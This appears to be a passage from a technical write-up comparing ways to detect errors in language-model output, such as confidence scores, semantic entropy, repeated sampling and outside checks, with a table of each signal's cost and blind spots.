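A failed test shows that a program's code conflicts with the requirement being tested, assuming the test is right. Passing shows only that the code meets that requirement for the inputs tested, and it won't reveal a comment that contradicts the code.

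Ordinary prose has no such mechanical check. A second model could look for contradictions between pairs of sentences, but 20 sentences make 190 pairs, and some contradictions involve more than two sentences. For example, any two of the statements "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Anna" can be true together, but all three can't. The second model can also make mistakes, so its result is less certain than a Sudoku program's.

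A sensible approach is to use signals that need no extra computation after generation, such as the commit-time score and its variance, to decide which answers need attention, and to use outside checks wherever the task allows them. Sampling justifies its extra computation mainly when no direct check exists. The table lists what each signal can be expected to detect, including some cases that no experiment has yet tested.

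| Signal | Extra cost | What it can detect | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time score | None | Doubt when the model commits a token | Confident tokens that later text contradicts |
| Final-pass score | One model call | Tokens that clash with the finished text | Wrong tokens that get high confidence because they are visible |
| Leave-one-out score | One call per token | A single error among correct neighbours | Errors that support one another |
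| Prediction changes, KL divergence | Almost none | Predictions that shift as the text fills in | A rule that gives the same wrong token at every step |
| Temporal semantic entropy | Extracting a result from each draft | A result that keeps changing | Faulty steps below a stable result |
| Draft distance | A small similarity model at each step | Drafts that change in meaning | A change in one number |
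| Repeated samples | Several complete answers | Questions on which runs disagree | The same error in every run |
| GPT-2 perplexity | One pass through a small model | Text that isn't fluent | Fluent contradictions |
| Outside check | Very low for puzzles; higher for code and prose | Broken rules, wrong sums, failed tests | Anything that the check doesn't cover |
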